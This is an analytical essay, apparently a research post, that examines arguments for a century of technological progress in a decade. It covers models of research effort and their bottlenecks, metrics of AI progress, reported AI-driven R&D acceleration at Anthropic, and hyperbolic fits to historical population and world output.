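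TFP may not be a fair measure, though. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to rising spending on services and to workers moving around the country less. Neither has much to do with research. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that technology advances mostly through new categories, such as cars replacing horses, so a decline within each category could be misleading. Bloom and colleagues checked broader measures that should capture new categories, including years of life saved by medicine and the sales and market value of companies. These also took increasing effort to improve. Clancy concludes that the pattern has few exceptions, but that nobody has measured ideas directly and that badly run research institutions could be part of the cause.

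More recent work offers other explanations. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of American manufacturing which found that the returns to companies' research had risen since the late 1970s, while competition made existing knowledge obsolete faster. The paper's own analysis sorted about 300,000 economics articles into 90 topics. Individual topics rose and declined, but new ones replaced them and total output kept growing. Still, the number of authors grew by 4.7% a year, against 3.2% for papers. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* suggests that this is partly because economists increasingly publish in journals outside the sample. Counting papers also doesn't measure how much each one adds. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

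These disputes change the size of the result more than its direction. In the conservative case, halving β to 1.2 raises the total to about 515 years of progress, and doubling it to 4.8 lowers the total to about 150. The cause of the slowdown matters more than the exact value of β. If new products struggle because customers adopt them slowly or rivals quickly make them obsolete, a huge number of AI researchers could produce many more inventions without raising TFP in proportion.

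### Equipment and laboratories

So far the calculation has counted only thinking as an input to research, but researchers also need laboratories, instruments, and people or robots to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse include these by replacing S with C^0.7 · P^0.3, where C is cognitive work and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes to labour.

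If P stays fixed, cognitive work must initially jump 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold to reach a tenfold pace, which is 3.73 times as much. It must also then grow about 43% faster to maintain that pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the total requirement up from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold. The conservative case still gives about 170 years of progress with no new equipment.

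The paper overstates the margin when it compares this requirement with its forecast. The text describes the conservative forecast for the rise in AI effort as "ten billion-fold", but the table gives ten million. The forecast therefore exceeds the requirement by a factor of a thousand, not a million.

The bigger problem is the formula itself, which allows enough thinking to make up for any shortage of equipment. That may be roughly true for small changes. If a laboratory has one reactor, a second chemist can help choose better tests, but the millionth probably can't. The historical estimates provide little evidence about what happens when only the thinking grows, because they count equipment as part of research effort and describe a period when spending on scientists and instruments could grow together.

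### When more researchers stop helping

Phil Trammell, an economist and co-author of the review by Trammell and Korinek, suggested a less favourable equation, which MacAskill and Moorhouse include in a footnote. Some research tasks are easy to do in parallel, and a growing population of AI researchers would do those first. The remaining tasks would increasingly have to wait for earlier results. To represent this, progress depends on the logarithm of effort:

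growth rate of A = θ · ln S

The constant θ and the units of S are chosen so that a small increase in effort has the same effect as before. The two equations therefore nearly agree for small changes but diverge enormously for large ones.

| Rise in effort | Pace with λ = 0.75 | Pace with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 20-fold | 9.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000-fold | 178 times | 6.2 times |
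| 10 million-fold | 178,000 times | 13 times |

Neither column includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. For a ten-million-fold rise, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate TFP growth of 19.6% a year, about 13 times the 1.5% baseline they use here. They accept that this is too close to the tenfold threshold for the case to remain clear, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

The result is worse for the claim because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade, when effort has finished rising. If effort grows steadily, the average pace is seven times the baseline, so the decade contains about 70 years of progress. With β at 2.4 added back, it contains about 35. Reaching a full century without the β effect would take a 26-billion-fold rise in effort, which is between the conservative and aggressive scenarios.

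There is no strong evidence for the logarithmic shape or for λ = 0.75 at these scales, and the choice between them changes the conservative case from 280 years to 35. This choice seems to be the weakest point in the argument, weaker than the disputed value of β.

Researchers would still have to wait for some results under either equation. Suppose testing a new type of drug in people takes six years, and designing the next type requires the results. Then only one complete round and part of another would fit in a decade, however many AI systems worked on it.

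### Replies to the bottlenecks

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress below the simple estimate, but they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that overall progress is an average over fields, so slow fields need not hold back the total. Advances in mathematics, computer science and areas that rely on simulation could be enough, even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance at all.

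That works for their broad definition of progress, but less well for TFP, which weights fields by their market value. A revolution in pure mathematics might barely affect it. They also note that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its productivity rises quickly, as happened with American farming, which now makes up less than 1% of GDP. TFP could therefore give the least weight to the fields that progress fastest.

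They also expect AI to use experiments much better. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative tests, reanalyse old data, and replace some tests with simulations. Human workers directed by AI could run more experiments at first, and robots could take over later. This is a good reply to the equipment problem, since P would grow instead of staying fixed. It is less convincing for experiments that must run in sequence. Better planning could reduce the number of rounds, but it would not make a patient respond to a drug sooner. Simulations can replace a test only where researchers understand the system well enough to trust them.

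MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI researchers could do things people can't, such as master many fields at once or study a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes. But these advantages mostly increase cognitive effort, and the scenarios already contain far more of that than the simple equation requires. They would help with the bottlenecks only if better insight could replace measurements. A delay of a few years between research and its results is a smaller problem, because it would postpone the fast decade without preventing it.

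The claim is therefore most plausible for research whose results computers can check on their own, such as mathematics and software. A 3.5-fold rise in TFP within ten years also requires fast progress in the physical economy. The replies support the possibility of such progress but don't show that it is likely.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a similar claim about biology and medicine, one of the harder cases. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in these fields into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". This is also a speed-up of about ten times, but he based it on judgement rather than an equation. He argues that a few broadly useful discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that increasing the number of talented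 researchers could make such discoveries come much faster. He also lists limits that intelligence cannot simply remove, including the time that cells and animals take to respond, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, and laws that protect people in clinical trials. He expects AI to find ways around some of these over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious about biology and medicine, and name drug development as an area where progress would speed up less.

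## Measuring AI progress in years

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast depends on how fast AI improves, which people often express in years too. They might say that one developer is "six months ahead" of another, or that a single future year could bring "three years of AI progress". The method is the same as for the economy, but the indicator describes AI models, so ten years of AI progress could come with far more or far less than ten years' worth of TFP growth.

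Most AI tests are poor indicators of progress because scores cannot exceed 100%. The newsletter Understanding AI cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many subjects. The best score was 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025 and had reached 44.7% with Google's Gemini 3.1, but gains must slow as models approach full marks. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that tracks the field, finds that models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to last for years. Forecasters therefore use indicators with no upper limit.

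### Effective compute

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing power to reach the same performance, it doubles effective compute. A developer who also uses five times as much computing power has ten times the effective compute.

A common rule of thumb is that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with computing power and algorithms each contributing a little over threefold. At that rate, a 1,000-fold rise equals three years of progress. If the normal rate were fivefold a year, the same rise would equal 4.3 years.

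This measure is convenient for forecasting because companies plan their spending on chips years ahead. However, it tracks what goes into a model, so researchers must separately estimate what the model will be able to do. The gain from algorithms is also hard to measure. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. The gain looks enormous on some tasks, where older methods might not match these models with any affordable amount of computing power, but it is small on others.

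### Epoch's index

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model uses all the available results to estimate each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty together. This allows comparisons between old and new models even if they were never evaluated on the same test, as long as results from other models link the two sets of tests.

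Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) are 17 points apart, which gives two answers:

- at the pace since April 2024, 17 / 15 = 1.1 years of progress
- at the pace before April 2024, 17 / 8 = 2.1 years of progress

The two models came out thirteen months apart, so progress was about normal by the recent baseline and twice as fast as normal by the older one. Anyone who says AI made two years of progress in one year could be describing an acceleration that happened in 2024.

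Over short periods, uncertainty in the scores also matters. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost 7 points wide, or about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

The 2024 acceleration probably came from the switch to reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and found that three had sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit those three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single speedup from a change of method differs from hyperbolic growth, in which the pace would keep rising.

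All of this assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Changing the unit wouldn't matter, because the rise and the baseline would change in the same proportion. But stretching one part of the scale could create or remove an acceleration, and there is no agreed way to decide which scale is right.

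### Task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the tasks took people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time.

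A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable on tasks of that length. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it is natural to measure their growth in doublings. METR's January 2026 update gave different doubling times depending on the year the fit starts. The last column converts a 16-fold rise, such as from one hour to sixteen, into years of progress.

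| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Years of progress in a 16-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.1 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.0 |

A later correction to METR's method lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but the choice of starting year matters much more.

METR now has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the January update raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which is still few. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's result for the company's model Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In its June progress report, METR (2026) described agents that can rebuild some complex programs without seeing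 the original code, which would take a person weeks. But these tasks have unusually clear goals, and a few successes do not establish a 50% horizon. It is therefore unknown whether the best models of late 2026 are ahead of METR's trend.

### How far one group is behind another

A lag is the time by which one group of models trails another. The groups might be models from two countries, or open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which their developers keep private. The usual method is to find when the leader first reached the follower's current best score. This uses actual dates, so it needs no baseline rate.

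Researchers often report the gap between AI models in scores rather than time. Stanford HAI finds that the top closed model led the top open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Converting that lead into months requires the leader's past scores.

A lag also doesn't measure how long the follower will take to catch up. Suppose the follower is 5 points behind on Epoch's index and the leader has been gaining 15 points a year, which makes the lag four months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need six months to reach the leader's present score, and the leader's score will have risen by then.

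### The progress multiplier

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments, so a tool that doubles programming speed doesn't necessarily double the multiplier.

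The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, and total AI progress also depends on computing power. If algorithms and computing power each normally supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, a multiplier of 1.5 makes total progress 1.25 times as fast. A multiplier of 10 makes it 5.5 times as fast.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, better software could make progress faster and faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. In a companion paper, Forethought estimates how many years of AI progress could happen in a short period as a result, and gives the results as rounded probabilities. The model has three main inputs: how much software progress speeds up at first, how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, and how far software can improve before reaching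 its limits.

| Amount of AI progress | In one year or less | In four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

If software normally supplies half of AI progress but has to supply all of it here, fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve, on average, six times as fast as it does now. Fitting ten years into one requires software to improve twenty times as fast, and fitting ten years into four months requires sixty times as fast. The probabilities apply only once AI has automated AI research, and they depend on judgements about inputs that nobody has yet observed at that stage. They are most useful for showing what one would have to believe to expect progress this fast.

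### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, two AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the working time of AI agents and people. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work, although until June they had worked less than people in total. Between January and July, agents also became more successful at the tasks researchers gave them. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still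 a tiny part of what agents produced. In a September 2026 post titled *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, however, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

These figures describe the level of automation, which doesn't translate directly into a rate of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the whole job would take 74% as long, so progress would be 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace. If its share then stopped rising, progress would stay twice as fast but would not accelerate further.

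The real effect could be larger or smaller than this. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, which the 26% leaves out. On the other hand, agents may do work that nobody would have bothered to do before. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

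Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, and that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. Even if staff did half of their work 12 times as fast, they would be only about 1.8 times as fast overall, because the other half would take as long as before.

Code output is another measure that may mislead. In a post on Anthropic's growing output, Thomas Kwa of METR considers research that needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work used to take half of researchers' time, then writing code instantly could at most double useful output. A company whose code output much more than doubles must be using the code differently, for example to test more ideas, and the extra ideas may be worth less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his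 assumptions.

Research could also speed up a lot before AI automates all of it. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility and for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR has since tried to measure the speed-up directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026, interviewed employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

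The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year would bring nearly two years of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae, citing METR's list of limitations, notes that the baseline may have been unusually slow. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check.

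Anthropic's previous published estimate was 1.7. Its newer, unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that one could still argue this from the public models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Its rough guess is that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would be a fairly high multiplier in the terms of *AI 2027*. If algorithms normally supply half of progress and computing power grew at its usual rate, algorithms must have improved three times as fast as usual for total progress to double. Attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives a multiplier of about 2.6. The multiplier could be somewhat higher,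 because *AI 2027* measures it against research with no AI help, and Anthropic's researchers already had some during the baseline period.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI help is the cause. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, but the change was about the same size, so it could come from the same improvement in training, made a year later. On this account, the industry's best score sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic then caught up with the leading companies. That fits the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra, which show little or no acceleration since 2024.

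METR partly agrees. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since then. The evidence that might settle the matter isn't public. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. The remaining evidence is stronger for the claim that Anthropic sped up than for the claim that AI was the main reason.

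An industry's total revenue can also accelerate when no single company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total accelerated largely because Anthropic, which was growing faster, had come to make up more of it.

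Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research, which the company tests by asking whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI had sped up progress by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the central estimate in the private version of Anthropic's report was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

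The index's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot show whether the company is above or below two. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the size of AI's contribution was hard to determine. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

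## Dates from curves fitted to population and output

The oldest way of dating explosive growth needs no information about AI, whose progress has been measured for only a few years. A forecaster fits a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population or gross world product (GWP) covering thousands of years, then finds the year of the curve's singularity, when its value becomes infinite. That year only roughly marks when growth would become extremely fast, or when something would have to stop it.

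### From a growth rate to a date

If growth is hyperbolic, the date depends on only two numbers: the current growth rate g, and the exponent B in the rule g = s·y^B. When output y rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about B percent of itself. The growth rate therefore grows at the rate B·g, which means that

dg/dt = B·g², or equivalently d(1/g)/dt = −B

So 1/g falls by B every year. When it reaches zero, growth is infinite, which gives a simple rule:

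time left = 1 / (B·g)

At 3% annual growth, 1/g is 33.3 years. If B is 0.55, 1/g falls by 0.55 years each year and reaches zero after about 61 years. If B is 0.25, 1/g takes about 133 years to reach zero.

Growth rises slowly for most of that wait. With B at 0.55, it takes 30 years to go from 3% to 6% and passes 30% only in year 55, six years before the singularity. Errors in either input also change the date. If growth is 2.5% instead of 3%, the wait is 73 years instead of 61, and if B is twice as large, the wait is half as long.

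### Infinite population in November 2026

The best-known date of this kind is Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years.

They started from a difference between people and other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they run short of food and space, and then their numbers level off. People can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The paper therefore let the growth rate rise with population, which leads to the formula

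N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The three numbers come from a least-squares fit, which minimizes the squared errors, to 24 published estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958. The typical error was about 7%. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population.

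The fit gave a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day, 13 November, was not a serious prediction. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with actual population. The actual figures up to 2010 are from Roodman's data.

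| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | about 8.2 |

For three decades, the formula's population figures were too low. A list of replies to the paper on systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's website includes a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But with the published parameters, the formula's figure for that year is about equal to the actual population.

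The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier, in the mid-1970s. At its peak in 1968 it was 2.1%, compared with the formula's 1.7%. By the time it fell below the formula's rate, population was more than 10% ahead, and that lead took almost twenty years to disappear, so anyone comparing only population would have noticed the failure about two decades late.

The time-left rule shows the change sooner. With B at 1.01, the predicted singularity date was 2016 based on growth in 1968, 2078 based on growth in 2000, and 2111 based on growth in 2019, so each time the date moved later by more years than had passed.

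The formula failed because people stopped having more children as their resources grew. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that holding population constant would mean roughly halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. They thought this would be extremely difficult and would need some deliberate means of control. Average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s without any worldwide scheme. Population in November 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

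The paper gave two reasons for trusting the date, and both were weaker than they looked. One was that the forecast extended the record by only 4%, adding about 70 years to two thousand. But the forecast was longer than the whole record when measured in doublings, because the formula implies that population would double more than five times between 1958 and 2025, and it had doubled only about four times since the year 0.

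The other reason was that earlier observers would supposedly have found nearly the same date. The paper claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Even if that is right, it shows only that the feedback between population and growth had lasted until 1960. The formula also fails when extended far back, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

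### Later fits to population

Forty years later, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) estimated a later date for the singularity, 2052 give or take ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They argued that population, world output and stock prices all pointed to about that time.

They acknowledge that the data determine the date poorly. When they let a computer choose the date and the exponent together, many combinations fitted almost equally well, with errors that differed by a few percent at most. Fixing the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050 always gave an acceptable curve. A simple fit with the date left free gave 2078.

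To narrow the range, they gave the curve waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches. This cut the typical error by about three quarters and moved the best fit to 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They then repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, leaving out some of the earliest or latest points. Seven versions produced the range of 2052 ± 10. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a substantially different result, and they left it out of the range. This exception is worrying because that version came closest to a real back-test.

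The waves also add three adjustable parameters to a fit with few data points, so a smaller error is unsurprising. The population and world output fits share a date, but the agreement is looser than it seems because the first curve describes the number of people and the second describes the logarithm of GWP. Output itself would therefore rise even faster than a hyperbola.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They took this as a sign that humanity was already entering the transition, because growth in real systems slows before reaching a mathematical singularity. This may be true, but it makes the date hard to test, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown would support the singularity.

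The physicist Victor Yakovenko, of the University of Maryland, repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, the inverse of population, against time. If growth is hyperbolic with B equal to 1, the plot is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and extending that line to zero gives a date of 2030, a few years after the date predicted in 1960. After 2000, the data bend away from the line.

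However, Yakovenko finds that the fast hyperbola began only around 1700. Before that, population followed a much slower accelerating curve, with a singularity in the year 3130. Someone who fitted that curve in 1700 would have missed the later curve's singularity date by eleven centuries, which contradicts the claim that Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years of it. Yakovenko's finding also means that the famous straight line covers about three centuries instead of two thousand years or more.

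Since population can't become infinite, Yakovenko replaced the singularity with a peak. His modified curve follows the hyperbola until close to 2030, then peaks at 8.23 billion and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. In late 2026 the population is about 8.3 billion, already above the predicted maximum. The difference is small, and he used World Bank totals, which are slightly lower than the United Nations totals. But population is still growing, and nothing in the data so far supports such a steep fall.

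The date depends partly on how the modeller chooses to round off the curve. Yakovenko reports that singularities in 2040 or 2050 fit the data up to 2000 well, but that his way of rounding off the curve then can't match the years after 2000. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a curve that levels off without falling. He predicted that the yearly increase in population would peak in 2007, and later revised the year to 2000. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, finds that a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent. The population fits are good evidence that growth once accelerated, but only weak evidence about any particular year.

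### Roodman's random shocks

Roodman fitted GWP instead of population because he considers output a better guide to a society's capacity for invention. His model also lets shocks have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so the economy takes longer to reach any given level of output. A least-squares fit to a fixed curve instead treats an event such as the Black Death as an error, and its next prediction is back on the curve.

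Informally, the model is

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is GWP and δ is a small constant that allows for losses such as forgotten knowledge. A new shock arrives at every moment, independent of earlier ones. The mathematics, known as stochastic calculus, is the same kind that economists use to price stock options. Roodman chose s, B, δ and the typical size of the shocks to make the actual series as probable as possible, predicting each observation from the one before.

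His preferred version uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950. It gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 47%. A version with constant growth fits far worse, and the statistical test decisively rejects it.

In the simulated histories, the date when output reaches infinity depends heavily on chance. Of twenty histories that start in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and others have not done so by 5000 CE. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, half reach infinity by 2047. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

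Roodman's median date for output reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. That range reflects how precisely the data determine the model's parameters. The shocks add a separate spread. With the parameters fixed at their best estimates, his formulas imply that output reaches infinity between about 2038 and 2062 in 95% of futures.

Neither range allows for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The chance that output never explodes, about 1 in 10⁶⁹, is also calculated as if the equation were certain, so it's of little use as a real-world probability.

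The choice of data matters even within this one model:

| First observation | Observations after 1950 | B | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | every decade | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | every decade | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman says he mildly prefers the last row, for two reasons. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the time before language, when ideas may have spread very differently. Yearly figures also include booms and recessions that soon reverse, which could make the long-run feedback look weaker than it is. Using yearly data moves the date by 26 years, even though the economic history is the same.

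### Testing the model on the past

For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated the path of output to that date. He then calculated the percentile at which actual output fell among the simulations. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The last four results, from 1990 onwards, were all at low percentiles. So the model underestimated the speed of the Industrial Revolution, even after it had begun, and overestimated growth in recent decades. Several errors in a row in the same direction also suggest that the shocks are not independent. Fast and slow periods tend to last, which the model doesn't allow for, so the true uncertainty about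 the date is probably larger than the calculated spread.

The predicted date was unreliable when tested on data that ended earlier. With the series cut off in 2000, Roodman obtained a median date of 2031 for output becoming infinite. Adding data through 2019 moved the median to 2047, so the expected wait fell only from 31 years to 28 in 19 years. The economist Brad DeLong's estimates of historical output, also cut off in 2000, gave a median of 2022, which has passed without output becoming infinite.

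### How the model treats slow growth

Applying the time-left rule to 2019 gives a later date than the model's 2047. GWP grew by about 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019, and with B at 0.55 that leaves 52 years, until 2071. Using only the final year's growth of 2.9% gives 2082. The model's date is much earlier because it calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from recent growth rates.

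For each period, the table compares actual growth with the rate the fitted equation implies, without shocks, for an economy of the size reached at the start of that period.

| Period | Growth implied by the fit | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–80 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2000–10 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 2010–19 | 6.2% | 3.6% |
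| From 2019 | 7.4% | |

The growth rate implied by the fit rises steadily, while the actual rate fell after the 1960s and then stayed between 3% and 4%. By 2019 the implied rate was about twice the actual rate. In the model, this difference comes from negative random shocks. Each shock is independent of the last, so past negative shocks don't make future ones more likely, and growth on the median path speeds up immediately.

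On that path, output in 2026 would be about two-thirds higher than in 2019. At the long-run average growth rate of 3% a year, it would be only 23% higher. That shortfall would not refute the model, because its shocks are large enough that roughly one simulated path in six grows that slowly, but it would add to several earlier low results.

Roodman acknowledges that growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts. But he argues that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and that nobody can yet tell a permanent change from a pause lasting a century. This is a good reason not to rule out another acceleration, but a much weaker reason to expect one when his model predicts it.

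### Why the date is so fragile

The predicted date of the singularity depends heavily on the last few data points. Errors in ancient figures matter much less, at least in Roodman's model. When he reduced all past output by his estimate of its uncertainty, which cut the earliest figures by almost two-thirds, the median date moved only from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures by the same factors moved it to 2043. Recent observations matter more because they are more numerous and more precise, and because they cover the part of the curve where a small change in slope moves the singularity by decades.

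The estimated date also depends on the error model. The economist Michael Kremer, who attributed the acceleration to larger populations having more ideas, fitted population growth by least squares and found a B of 1.03. Roodman's method gives 0.56 for population, although over a somewhat different period. For the same current growth rate, the lower exponent makes the wait almost twice as long. Roodman objects that Kremer's method adds a separate error to each observed growth rate without modeling how a shock would affect later growth.

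The choice of indicator moves the date even further. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2175 when fitted to population alone and 2028 when fitted to output per person. The output-per-person fit is poor, however, and its typical simulation starting in 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE.

All of these dates assume that the feedback between population and output will continue. For most of history, more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas and more output. More output no longer leads to more people, as the failure of the 1960 formula shows. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if ideas get harder to find, it is no mystery that growth hasn't risen since 1880. Growth could accelerate again if more output again leads to more researchers. A commenter on Roodman's post objects more simply that models of early growth naturally stop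 working at some point, so the failure of this one needs no deep explanation.

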